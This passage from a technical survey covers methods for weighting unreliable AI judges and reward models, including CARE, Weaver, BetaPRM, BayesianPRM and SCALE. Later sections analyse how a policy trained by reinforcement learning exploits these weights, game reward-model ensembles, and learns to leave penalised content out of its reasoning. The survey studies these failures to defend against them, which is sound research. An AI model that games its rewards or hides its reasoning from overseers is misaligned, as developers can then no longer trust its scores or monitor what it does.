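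Designers can try to avoid this by choosing sources that fail in different ways. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) looked for wrong reference answers in a benchmark of database queries. Four language models wrote their own queries, and a set of simple rules compared these with the reference by results, structure and fit to the question. Votes from different kinds of rule had an average correlation of only 0.08. A label model combined the votes, and its most confident verdicts trained a second model to predict which language model to trust on which kind of query. The final system had an F1 score (combining precision and recall) of 0.919 on 298 hand-checked items, compared with 0.890 for a majority vote of the four models.

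### Modelling a shared taste for length: CARE

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to separate the judges' shared errors from quality. They assume that several hidden factors drive the judges' scores. One is quality, and the others are confounders, such as a shared preference for long answers.

The version called CARE-SVD assumes that scores and hidden factors follow a joint normal distribution. The inverse of the scores' covariance matrix then has the form

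$$\Theta = S - L$$

The matrix $S$ holds direct links between pairs of judges and is mostly zeros. $L$ holds the effect of the hidden factors, and its rank is at most their number. The estimation has five steps:

1. Compute the covariance matrix of the judges' scores and invert it.
2. Find matrices $S$ and $L$ whose difference is close to this inverse, with penalties that favour zeros in $S$ and a low rank in $L$.
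3. Compute the eigenvectors of $L$. Each one lists how strongly the judges respond to one hidden factor.
4. Treat the factor with the largest eigenvalue as quality and the others as confounders.
5. Weight the judges by how strongly they respond to the quality factor. Zhao and colleagues found that it also helps to subtract their responses to the confounders when the factors overlap.

The fourth step carries most of the risk. If the judges' preference for length explains more of the shared variation than quality does, CARE-SVD treats length as quality. The theory also requires quality and the confounders to affect the judges in clearly different patterns, so a bias that affects every judge in the same pattern as quality would go undetected.

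The method does separate quality from a bias that only some judges have. In one test, the panel had ten language models, two human raters and two simple programs, one that reacted to length and one that reacted to keywords. On the quality factor, the humans had loadings of 0.34 and the length program had 0.10. On the second factor, the length program had 0.74, a small Gemma model had 0.60 and the humans had less than 0.1.

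A second version, CARE-Tensor, treats quality and the confounder as yes-or-no variables, which gives four hidden states. It splits the judges into three groups with no direct links between them and averages the three-way products of scores across the groups. Under suitable conditions, these averages have only one decomposition, whereas several sets of hidden factors can fit pairwise statistics equally well. The decomposition gives each state's frequency and each judge's average score in that state, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a response is good.

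With panels of 11 to 20 small language models, CARE-SVD had the lowest average error on all six datasets with numerical ratings. The headline reduction of 26.8% is relative to a majority vote on UltraFeedback. Relative to a plain average, the reduction was 9% on that dataset and between 5% and 33% overall. On six classification and preference datasets, accuracy was as follows:

| Dataset | Plain average | Dawid-Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
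|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55.1% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-Better | 72.6% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-Safer | 71.7% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 63.4% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 68.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat the plain average on every dataset, but Dawid-Skene did worse than the plain average on four and CARE-SVD did worse on three. Both versions of CARE used some labels, because Zhao and colleagues chose the strength of the penalties using a labelled 15% of each dataset.

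### Weighting weak verifiers: Weaver

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, a system that uses weak supervision to pick the best of many answers. Weaver combines 33 reward models and AI judges, called verifiers. It rescales each verifier's scores to run from 0 to 1, uses a threshold to turn them into yes-or-no verdicts, and drops verifiers that give the same verdict almost every time. It uses a small labelled set to choose the threshold and estimate the overall share of correct answers.

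Weaver then estimates two numbers for each verifier: how often it accepts correct answers and how often it rejects wrong ones. For any two verifiers that err independently, the probability that both say "yes" is

$$\pi\,p_i\,p_j + (1-\pi)\,f_i\,f_j$$

where $\pi$ is the share of correct answers, and $p$ and $f$ are the rates at which a verifier accepts correct and wrong answers. Weaver adjusts $p$ and $f$ until such formulas match the observed verdicts of all the verifiers and pairs. Bayes' rule turns the verdicts on each answer into a probability that it is correct, and Weaver picks the answer with the highest one.

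Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. On average, its first answer was right 68.4% of the time and its most common answer 72.2%. The answer Weaver chose was right 87.7% of the time, close to the 91.9% of questions for which at least one answer was correct. Weaver also beat a plain average of the same verifiers by 2.4 to 10.1 points. This shows what the weights add better than the comparison with the most common answer, which is chosen without verifiers.

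Accuracy depends heavily on which verifiers are kept and how the score threshold is set. In one test, dropping verifiers with extreme verdict rates raised accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%. A fixed threshold of 0.5 gave 79.0% accuracy, while a threshold set using 1% of the labels gave 84.5% in one test and 87.5% in another.

### When learned weights beat a plain average

Weighting helps little when the sources are about equally good. If two independent judges have standard errors of 1 and 1.1, the best weights reduce the variance by only 1% compared with equal weights. With standard errors of 1 and 2, they reduce it by 36%. This helps explain why results differ between experiments. Kohli's nine judges had accuracies between 64% and 72% on MNLI, and weighting them by accuracy raised the panel's score by 0.2 points. Weaver's verifiers differed in accuracy by about 30 points on average, and the models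 in CARE's panels ranged from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters.

Estimated weights also contain errors of their own. Suppose the judges' errors are normal with mean zero, and someone estimates the covariance matrix of $J$ judges from $n$ responses of known quality. On new responses, the expected variance of the combined score is

$$\frac{n-1}{n-J}$$

times the minimum. For 33 judges and 50 responses, the factor is 2.9. In the example with two near-duplicates and one independent judge, the best weights reduced the variance from 0.51 to 0.47. With 20 labelled responses, the estimated weights give 0.53, which is worse than the plain average. They break even at about 28 responses, and with 100 they give 0.48.

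Saad-Falcon and colleagues saw the same effect. Weights fitted to all the labels beat a plain average of the verifiers by a mean of 7.8 points. Fitting them to only 1% of the labels lowered accuracy by about 20 points, far more than the gain. Weaver can use so few labels because it needs them only for the threshold and the share of correct answers, and estimates the verifiers' accuracies from unlabelled verdicts. This estimate assumes that the verifiers err independently.

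The loss on AlphaNLI, which Kohli attributes to overfitting, more likely arose because the weights used the correlations between judges' errors but not how often each judge erred. A poor judge with unusual errors could therefore receive a high weight. Overfitting is a less likely cause because the factor above is only 1.01 with nine judges and 800 items for fitting the weights.

When labels are scarce, shrinking the estimated weights toward equal weights works, as it does for raters with few labels. In the three-judge example with 20 labelled responses, the midpoint between the estimated and equal weights gives a variance of 0.50, lower than either set gives alone.

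## Reliability estimates for rewards during reinforcement learning

The weights in the previous section come from a fixed set of responses. During reinforcement learning the policy keeps changing, and a reward model that scored its early responses accurately may score later ones inaccurately. Several recent methods therefore estimate how reliable each reward is, and some recompute that estimate with every batch of training data.

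### Learning the variance together with the prediction

Inverse-variance weighting needs to know the variances, and a neural network can predict them. Suppose a reward model outputs both a score for each response and a standard deviation $s$ for its error. If the errors are normal, the loss for a residual $r$ is

$$\frac{r^2}{2s^2} + \log s$$

A larger $s$ shrinks the first term and increases the second. The derivative with respect to $s$ is zero when $s^2 = r^2$. The gradient with respect to the predicted score is proportional to $r/s^2$, so each measurement has a weight of $1/s^2$.

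Similar responses get similar values of $s$, so $s^2$ settles near the average squared residual for responses of that kind. That average is large when the feedback is noisy or when the model has not yet learned to score such responses. With a residual of 2, raising $s$ from 1 to 2 lowers the loss from 2 to 1.19 without improving the prediction. It also cuts the weight from 1 to 0.25, which slows learning on hard cases, as a redescending loss does.

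Once $s$ matches the size of the residual $r$, the pull on the prediction is $1/r$. A response with a residual of 0.1 then pulls 20 times as hard as one with a residual of 2. Under squared loss, the response with the larger residual would pull 20 times as hard.

*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem on a sine wave with almost no noise. With squared loss, the network fitted the curve after about 100,000 updates. With learned variance, it still missed part of the curve after 10 million. By then, a point in the badly fitted region had about a hundredth of the influence it would have had with equal weights. In a second test, the network predicted how a sliding object would move. It gave a high variance to a fraction of the data and essentially ignored the most important cases,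 those with non-trivial physical interactions.

Their remedy multiplies each measurement's loss by $s^{2\beta}$ and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. The weight becomes $1/s^{2-2\beta}$, so $\beta = 0$ gives the original method and $\beta = 1$ gives equal weights. They recommend starting with $\beta = 0.5$. At that setting, if $s$ matches the size of the residual, every measurement's gradient with respect to the prediction has the same size, as it would under absolute loss.

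On the sliding task, this cut the prediction error from 0.0192 to 0.0064, but plain squared loss already reached 0.0068. Squared loss was the most accurate method, or statistically tied with it, on all 12 standard regression datasets, while $\beta = 0.5$ did so on seven and the original method on five. The remedy thus mostly undoes damage that the weights had caused. Compared with squared loss, learning the variance adds an estimate of uncertainty. However, these datasets had no deliberately corrupted labels, which is where the weights should help most.

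### BetaPRM: a success rate and its reliability

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, usually by predicting the chance that continuing from that step will lead to the right answer. To make training labels, developers have a language model write, say, 16 continuations from the step and count how many succeed. If the true chance is 50%, the observed share has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. Standard PRM training nevertheless uses that share as the exact target.

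Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, introduced BetaPRM, which predicts the chance of success $\mu$ together with a concentration $\kappa$ that expresses how reliable the prediction is. The two numbers define a beta distribution over the true chance, with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

If $\mu$ is 0.8, $\sigma$ is 0.18 at a concentration of 4 and 0.04 at a concentration of 99.

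Training maximises the probability of the observed count, $K$ successes out of $N = 16$. Under this model, the 16 continuations carry about as much information on $\mu$ as

$$\frac{16}{1 + 15/(\kappa+1)}$$

independent ones, which is 4 at a concentration of 4 and 13.9 at 99. This is the formula for the effective number of judges, with an error correlation of $1/(\kappa+1)$. A low concentration therefore weakens a step's pull on $\mu$, much as a high variance does, and the same shortcut is available: training can accommodate a surprising count by lowering $\kappa$ instead of improving $\mu$. BetaPRM also adds a penalty proportional to $|\mu - K/N|\,\kappa$, with $\mu$ held constant, which lowers the concentration further wherever prediction and count disagree. The concentration reflects how wrong the model tends to be on similar steps, whatever the reason.

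The researchers used BetaPRM to choose the best of 16 answers to visual mathematics problems. They scored each answer by averaging $\mu$ over its steps and subtracting a penalty that grew with the share of steps whose $\sigma$ exceeded a threshold. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with a standard PRM, depending on the underlying model. Tuning may explain part of this gain, because the researchers chose the penalty and threshold from 15 combinations, while the standard PRM had no comparable settings to tune.

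BetaPRM can also reduce computation. The system first writes four answers instead of all 16, and stops if the best one's pessimistic score is higher than every other answer's optimistic score. Otherwise it rewrites a promising answer from a doubtful step onwards. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than writing all 16 answers and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points. Both experiments concern choosing answers after training, and neither used the concentration to weight rewards during reinforcement learning.

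### BayesianPRM: fit and caution

A reward model can also be wrong because it learned about a different policy. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate this error from ordinary prediction error. Let $q_1$ be the chance of success under the policy that wrote the labelled continuations, and $q_2$ the chance under the policy that now uses the reward. A predicted reward $r$ then has an error of

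$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2)$$

Suppose the prediction is 0.75, the labelling policy succeeds 70% of the time from this step, and the current policy succeeds 40% of the time. The total error is 0.35, of which 0.05 is prediction error and 0.30 comes from the change of policy. More labels from the labelling policy could remove only the 0.05.

Their method, BayesianPRM, attaches 20 small reward predictors to one language model and gives predictor $m$ a weight proportional to

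$$\exp\left(\frac{\ell_m}{\beta_1} - \frac{r_m}{\beta_2}\right), \qquad \ell_m = K\log r_m + (N-K)\log(1-r_m)$$

The first term rewards a good fit to the observed count. A new step has no count, so a small network predicts this part of the weights from the step and the 20 predictions. The network trains on a fifth of the data, which the predictors never trained on.

The second term gives lower predictions more weight. If two predictors fit equally well and predict 0.7 and 0.8, the default $\beta_2$ of 0.05 makes the weight of the lower one $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times that of the other. The combined reward is then 0.71, compared with 0.75 under equal weights.

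Averaged over four benchmarks, BayesianPRM lowered the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) from 0.209 with a standard PRM to 0.173. It chose the best of 16 answers with 56.5% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for the standard PRM and 55.4% for a plain average of the 20 predictors. Removing either term of the weight lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points, similar to the variation between training runs on a single benchmark. In these tests, BetaPRM's Brier score of 0.225 was worse than the standard PRM's, but its accuracy of 55.7% was higher.

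The caution term helps when the current policy is weaker than the one that produced the labels, because the predicted rewards are then too high. Qiao and colleagues confirmed this direction of error with a 2-billion-parameter policy. But reinforcement learning is meant to improve the policy, and if the policy becomes stronger than the labelling policy, $q_1 - q_2$ turns negative, the predicted rewards become too low, and the caution term lowers them further. The researchers acknowledge that their correction works in only one direction.

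### SCALE: a weight from the current batch

An agent may take dozens of actions before anyone can tell whether it completed its task. To assign credit to individual actions, many training methods use a critic, a model that predicts the eventual reward from each intermediate point. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) found that a standard critic's accuracy in ranking alternative actions fell towards chance for actions far from the end of a task.

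Their method, SCALE, adds a second output to the critic: the probability $p$ that the task will succeed. An action that raises this probability from 0.3 to 0.5 earns a credit of 0.2, plus a shrinking share of later changes. SCALE multiplies this success credit by a constant and by a reliability weight $c$, then adds it to the usual credit. The weight is

$$c = \left[1 - \frac{\text{BS}}{\bar S(1-\bar S)}\right]\left[1 - \frac{\text{Var}(S-p)}{\text{Var}(S)}\right]$$

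with each bracket limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here $S$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\bar S$ is the success rate in the batch, and BS is the critic's Brier score. The denominator $\bar S(1-\bar S)$ is the Brier score of a critic that always predicts the success rate, so a critic that does no better than this gets zero weight.

Suppose the success rate is 40% and the Brier score is 0.144. The first bracket is $1 - 0.144/0.24 = 0.4$. If the predictions are right on average, the second bracket is also 0.4, so $c = 0.16$. The brackets differ only when the predictions are too high or too low on average, because the Brier score equals the variance of the errors plus the square of their average. If the predictions were an average of 10 percentage points too high, with the same error variance, $c$ would only drop to 0.14.

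SCALE was the only one of these three methods to use its reliability estimate in reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores for the language model Qwen3-8B on two tests of tool use:

| Success credit | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 43.97 |
| Without a reliability weight | 48.00 | 45.83 |
| Weighted by the first bracket | 49.25 | 47.04 |
| Weighted by the second bracket | 50.00 | 47.81 |
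| Weighted by both | 51.75 | 49.12 |

About two thirds of the gain from success credit depends on the reliability weight. The brackets are nearly equal, so using both roughly squares the weight. The extra gain in the last row may come from giving the success credit less influence overall.

The weight $c$ is a single number for the whole batch. Success is easier to predict near the end of a task, so good predictions there can raise the weight on early actions, where the critic is least reliable.

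### The Adaptive Robust Estimator: a weight from the other rewards

The robust batch average described in the section on M-estimation, which Li and colleagues call the Adaptive Robust Estimator, weights each reward by its distance from the others in its block. It doesn't need a separate prediction of reliability.

The estimator's gains under added noise were uneven. In one comparison using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 50% to 60% on AMC23, a difference of four problems, but fell from 16.7% to 10.0% on AIME24, a difference of two. In a drone-navigation task, the estimator raised the success rate from 3.7% to 6.3% in one set of unfamiliar environments and from 2.3% to 4.7% in another.

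The protection makes the estimate somewhat less precise. Li and colleagues prove that when rewards have finite variance and there are many blocks, the estimator's variance is $\pi/2 \approx 1.57$ times that of the ordinary mean, so it needs about 57% more rewards to match the mean's precision.

### What each estimate measures, and how soon it goes out of date

| Method | Evidence of reliability | When the evidence goes out of date |
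|---|---|---|
| Learned variance | Residuals of the current fit | When the fit changes faster than $s$ can follow |
| BetaPRM | Success counts from an earlier policy | When the current policy's chances of success change |
| BayesianPRM | Held-out success counts from an earlier policy | At the same point, but refitting a small network updates the weights |
| SCALE | Task outcomes in the current batch | After one batch, when new outcomes replace them |
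| Adaptive Robust Estimator | Other rewards in the current batch | After one batch, when new rewards replace them |

BetaPRM's concentration does not show whether its evidence is out of date. If a step had a 40% chance of success when the labels were made and has a 70% chance now, BetaPRM can still predict 40% with high concentration, because its training did not account for changes in the policy.

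Qiao and colleagues' results suggest how much fresh evidence can help. Their main version of BayesianPRM learned from continuations by older models. When they fitted the small weighting network to continuations from the current policy instead, the average Brier score fell from 0.173 to 0.123. Accuracy in choosing answers barely changed, from 56.5% to 56.75%. Choosing an answer requires only that the rewards rank the answers correctly, which they can do even if they are all too high.

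Fresh counts take a lot of computation, since 1,000 steps with 16 continuations each require 16,000 continuations. SCALE's evidence takes almost no extra computation because training already produces the outcomes. However, there is less evidence than the number of predictions suggests, because a batch of 64 attempts with 20 actions each gives 1,280 predictions to check but only 64 separate outcomes. The check must also happen before the critic trains on that batch, or $c$ will partly measure how well the critic has memorised the results.

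Recent evidence can still be wrong. SCALE evaluates the critic with the same success test that defines the task, so if that test passes some failed attempts, a critic that learns to predict the false passes gets a higher weight. The Adaptive Robust Estimator uses no outside evidence. If a reward model overrates long answers and most answers in the batch are long, the robust average is also too high, and a correctly scored short answer looks like the outlier.

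### Rare successes that look like outliers

Li and colleagues treat heavy-tailed rewards as a source of instability, but on a hard problem an extreme reward may be the most useful one in the batch. If a policy succeeds on one of 16 attempts, the rewards are a single 1 and fifteen 0s. A robust average would be 0, and an estimator with a sharp cut-off would give the success no weight.

What happens next depends on how training uses the robust average. In Li and colleagues' formula, it replaces only the mean, not the standard deviation:

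| | Ordinary mean | Robust average of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for the success | 3.87 | 4.13 |
| Credit for each failure | −0.26 | 0 |

Training still reinforces the successful attempt but no longer penalizes the responses that led to failures. If training instead multiplied each attempt's loss by its robust weight, the success would contribute nothing to the update.

A robust average also causes problems when used to estimate value. Suppose one action earns 100 points in one attempt out of 20 and nothing otherwise, while another always earns 2. The first is worth 5 points on average, but its median is 0, so a policy that compares medians would choose the second. Similarly, a step from which one continuation in 16 succeeds would have the same median as a step from which none succeed. SCALE has a milder form of this problem. When successes are rare, a critic that always predicts failure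 gets a weight of zero, so the success credit adds nothing to the usual credit until the critic can predict some of the successes.

Keeping every extreme reward is also risky. Suppose a policy solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and an automatic check passes every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. About half of the answers that pass are then wrong. Right and wrong answers that pass both receive a reward of 1, so no formula based on the size of the reward can separate them. If a second check had the same error rate and its errors were independent of the first's, about 99% of the answers that passed both checks would be right.

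## When the trained model exploits the weights

Each reinforcement learning update makes high-scoring responses more common, including those that score well by mistake. An automatic check that passes some wrong answers therefore does more harm than it would if those answers arrived at random. Sources can overrate a response, and reliability weights can raise its score further by favouring whichever source overrates it most.

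### Two ways to raise a weighted score

Suppose the reward for a response $y$ is a weighted sum of the scores $r_k$ from several sources, with weights that depend on the response:

$$R(y) = \sum_k w_k(y)\,r_k(y)$$

The product rule splits its gradient in two:

$$\nabla R = \sum_k w_k \nabla r_k + \sum_k r_k \nabla w_k$$

The score term, on the left, rewards responses that the sources score higher. The weight term, on the right, rewards changing the weights. With two sources whose weights sum to 1, the weight term is $(r_1 - r_2)\nabla w_1$. It rewards any change that makes the source giving the higher score look more reliable, whether or not that source is right, and it grows with the gap between the scores.

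If one source scores a response at 1.0 and another at 0.2, equal weights give a reward of 0.6. If rewording the response shifts the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, the reward rises to 0.92, although neither score has changed. With inverse-variance weights from a network that predicts each source's error, this shift occurs when the predicted standard error of the higher-scoring source falls to a third of its previous value.

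A policy could gain a lot by exploiting the weights, even before it searches for high scores. Suppose two judges make independent normal errors with mean 0 and a standard error of 1. The plain average of their scores is unbiased, but if a policy could always shift all the weight to whichever judge scored higher, the reward would be 0.56 points too high on average.

Redescending estimators have a similar weakness. In the earlier five-score example, the biweight estimate rose from 6.94 to 7.05 when the fifth score fell from 6.3 to 2.0, because the estimator discarded the lower score. A policy trained on that estimate would gain 0.11 points by giving a response that the fifth rater considered much worse. The Huber estimate was 6.95 in both cases, so the policy would gain nothing from the same change.

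Training code often blocks gradients through a network, but doing so for the weights would not help here. Reinforcement learning for language models samples whole responses and reinforces those with above-average rewards, without differentiating the reward. The difference in reward between two responses is exactly

$$\Delta R = \sum_k \bar w_k\,\Delta r_k + \sum_k \bar r_k\,\Delta w_k$$

where a bar means the average over the two responses. In the example, the first sum is zero and the second is $1.0 \times 0.4 - 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.32$. The policy receives that 0.32 regardless of how the code treats the weight network.

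### Holding the weights fixed

The weight term disappears if the weights don't depend on the response. Developers can give each source one weight and hold it constant while the policy trains. They can also let the weight vary with the prompt, because the policy does not choose its prompts. A judge can then count for less on maths than on conversation. Prompt-dependent weights offer less protection in long agent tasks, where the prompt for a later step includes the results of the policy's earlier actions.

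Fixed weights leave the score term in place, so the policy can still look for responses that a source overrates. If a careful source has a weight of 0.8 and a rough one has 0.2, each point of overrating adds 0.8 to the reward when it comes from the careful source and 0.2 when it comes from the rough one. Whether unequal weights make exploitation worse depends on how easy each source is to fool. Suppose the policy incurs a penalty of $b^2/2$ for drifting from its starting model when it pushes a source's error up by $b$ points. It then pushes each source's error up to that source's weight, $w_k$, and the reward ends up too high by $\sum_k w_k^2$. This excess is 0.68 for weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.50 for equal weights. If the rough source is easier to fool, so that the same error incurs a quarter of the penalty, the order reverses, with 0.80 for the unequal weights and 1.25 for equal ones.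 Inverse-variance weighting measures only random errors, so it can't determine which case applies.

Fixed weights also become outdated as the policy changes. Re-estimating them between rounds solves that problem but lets the policy's outputs affect the weights again, though more slowly. If the policy has adopted a style that two generous judges both score highly, a method that weights judges by their agreement will raise the weights of both.

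Training pressure can also make other evidence about reliability less informative. For example, if training penalises what a model writes in its reasoning, the model can learn to leave out whatever is penalised.

### Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted ensembles

Before researchers began to learn weights for each response, they tried simpler ways to make a group of reward models harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the members of such a group, called an ensemble. The last column applies each rule to the scores of 1.0 and 0.2:

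| Rule | Combined score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of the scores | 0.60 |
| Worst case | Lowest score | 0.20 |
| Uncertainty-weighted | Average minus $\lambda$ times the variance of the scores, here with $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.52 |

The worst-case rule puts all the weight on the lowest score. Its weights depend on the response, but the policy cannot gain by shifting them to a source that gives a higher score. If at least one source does not overrate a response, the combined score does not overrate it either.

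Like MaxMin-RLHF, the rule requires scores to share a zero point. A small penalty during reward-model training can provide this by pulling the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, as the standard of true quality. They used it to label pairs of responses, flipped 25% of the labels in some experiments, and trained five small reward models on the labels with different random seeds. They then used this ensemble either to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses or to train a 1.4-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning.

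In picking the best of several candidate responses, all three rules (mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted) beat a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, quality eventually fell under the mean as the number of candidates grew, but not under the other two rules. In reinforcement learning, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced this kind of decline, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues also added a small penalty for drift.

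Their design could not reveal every kind of shared error, because the large reward model supplied both the labels and the final evaluations. Any bias it had learned from people, such as favoring long answers, counted as true quality.

### Errors that every member makes

A penalty on disagreement can favour a bad response over a good one. Suppose response A has a true quality of 1.0 and three reward models score it 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6. Response B has a true quality of 0.2, but all three models score it 1.0. Both responses have a mean score of 1.0. The uncertainty-weighted rule lowers A's score to 0.95 and the worst-case rule lowers it to 0.6, while B keeps its score of 1.0 under both. A policy trained under either rule would therefore learn to produce responses like B.

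Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found real cases of this. For each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each of three tasks, which made 25 reward models per size and task. These 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed in which response they scored highest. On both tasks with human preference data, the top response out of 16 differed more than half the time between two models with different pretraining seeds.

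Those differences made ensembles useful. On a summarisation task, the summaries that a single large reward model picked as best beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared one pretrained model, and 90% for an ensemble of five separately pretrained models. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so these figures may be too high. An independently trained language model detected more reward hacking in the results of reinforcement learning than that evaluator did.

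Five hacks survived even in the more varied ensembles:

| Task | What changed during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | Share of answers in list form rose to about 50%, against about 8% in the preference data |
| Summaries trained on preferences | Length doubled |
| Summaries trained on preferences | The longest sequence shared with the source text doubled |
| Summaries trained for factual accuracy | Length fell |
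| Summaries trained for factual accuracy | Fewer summaries included numbers |

Lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the dialogue data, but the reward models still learned to overrate them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. If so, a reliability weight based on agreement between members would be highest far from the training data, where it should be lowest.

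### Fresh labels on new outputs

The obvious response is to have people label the policy's current outputs. If 8% of responses are lists, about 15% of random pairs contain exactly one list. If 50% are lists, half of the pairs do, so the same number of labels gives over three times as many direct comparisons between a list and a non-list.

Fresh labels help only if their source does not share the error. A human rater who likes the look of a list will approve it in new outputs as readily as in old ones. If the ensemble labels the new outputs, its errors carry over to the new labels. Afrin and Shihab ran a small pilot in which the calibrated mean of the judges supplied all the labels for three rounds of DPO on responses from the current policy. Choosing the prompts on which the judges disagreed most, rather than choosing at random, raised a held-out judge's score by 0.023 on average over three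 runs, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. The pilot was too small to settle whether the choice of prompts matters, and it did not test labels from an outside source.

New labels correct the reward model's errors on the current policy's outputs, but the next round of training can move the policy to errors that those labels do not cover. Labelling more often gives the policy less time to exploit an error, but it costs more.

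### Discounting uncertain rewards

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) reduces the value of actions whose rewards look unreliable. The method, UARD, keeps five estimates of each action's future reward and obtains three scores from simulated annotators. With the default settings, its formula simplifies to

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h}$$

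where $\mu$ is the average of the five estimates, $\sigma_m$ is their standard deviation and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the annotators' scores. If both standard deviations are 1, an action with an estimated value of 4 gets a score of 1.33 and loses to an action with a certain value of 2.

The main tests used a grid where the goal gave 10 points and trap squares gave a misleading 4 points. In the last 100 episodes on the largest grid, a standard deep Q-network visited the traps about 4,290 times, while UARD visited them 274 times, or 94% fewer. Three conservative training methods did no better than the standard network.

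On the smallest grid, Singha removed parts of the method to see which mattered:

| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.2 |
| Both uncertainties estimated but not used to discount | 13.5 |
| Discount based on annotators only | 9 |
| Discount based on value estimates only | 4 |
| Full UARD | 0 |

The simulated annotators made the traps easy to detect. One of them had a noise level of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so disagreement was higher on the squares the agent should avoid. UARD's justification also depends on large reward errors coming with high uncertainty. If all three annotators had liked the traps equally, $\sigma_h$ would have been near zero there.

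UARD avoided the traps but still did not complete the task well. On the largest grid, its average reward was 1.2, compared with 166 for the standard method. Much of that drop is intended, because the standard method got its reward from the traps. But an agent that went straight to the goal would average about 8, since the goal is worth 10 points and the shortest route loses about 2. The paper also misreports the gap between observed and true returns as 3.2. By its own definition, returns of 9.1 and −4.0 differ by 13.1, which is still far below the baseline's 77.6.

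Tests with simulated walking robots are hard to interpret for a similar reason. UARD's return stayed near a reference value of 110 while other methods reached about 350, and Singha treats the higher returns as a sign of exploitation. UARD's low return could equally come from a policy that is cautious or worse at walking.

The formula has another weakness when values are negative. Suppose one action has an estimated value of −6 and standard deviations that sum to 2, while another has a value of −3 with no uncertainty. The formula raises the first action's score to −2, so the agent prefers the worse and less certain action. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers the score only for positive values. Subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty instead of dividing by it would avoid this problem.

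### How much a search can inflate the score

Afrin and Shihab ask how far a search for high scores can push a panel's average above true quality. They split each judge's error into a shared part $c$ and a separate part $u_j$. With $J$ judges whose separate errors are independent and equally large,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad E[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

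Disagreement here is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. It does not include the error that the scores share, and averaging reduces only each score's separate error.

Now suppose the policy writes $K$ responses and the panel picks the one with the highest average score. The error of the chosen response cannot exceed the largest error among the $K$. If the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution with variance $v$, then for any positive number $t$

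$$E[\text{largest error}] \le \frac{\log K}{t} + \frac{tv}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\log K / v}$, which gives

$$E[\text{score} - \text{quality}] \le \bar b + \sqrt{2v\log K}$$

The constant $\bar b$ is the panel's average leniency on the prompt, which does not affect the choice.

The table applies the formulas to three panels of four judges, each with an error variance of 1:

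| Shared part of the variance | Disagreement | Variance $v$ of the mean's error | Search term, $K = 32$ | Search term, $K = 1{,}024$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.32 | 1.86 |
| 50% | 0.375 | 0.625 | 2.08 | 2.94 |
| 90% | 0.075 | 0.925 | 2.53 | 3.58 |

The panel with the least disagreement is the easiest to exploit. In the middle row, adding more judges with the same shared error could lower the search term at $K = 32$ from 2.08 to no less than 1.86. Raising $K$ from 32 to 1,024 increases the search term by 41% in every row.

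These are upper limits, and actual inflation can be much lower. In simulations with normally distributed errors and up to 32 responses, it never exceeded 56% of the limit. Afrin and Shihab also prove that, on average, the chosen response's quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice the search term. In the simulations, this shortfall never exceeded 12% of its limit. They did not test searches as large as 1,024 responses.

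The limits also hold for fixed unequal weights, with $v$ changed accordingly. When the search adapts to earlier scores, the limits hold only if the errors remain centred on zero and no more variable, given the search's history so far. A policy that has learned what fools the judges breaks this condition, because the judges then overrate its typical response. Afrin and Shihab state that their result does not cover a policy that develops together with its judges in this way.

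### An audit of five judges

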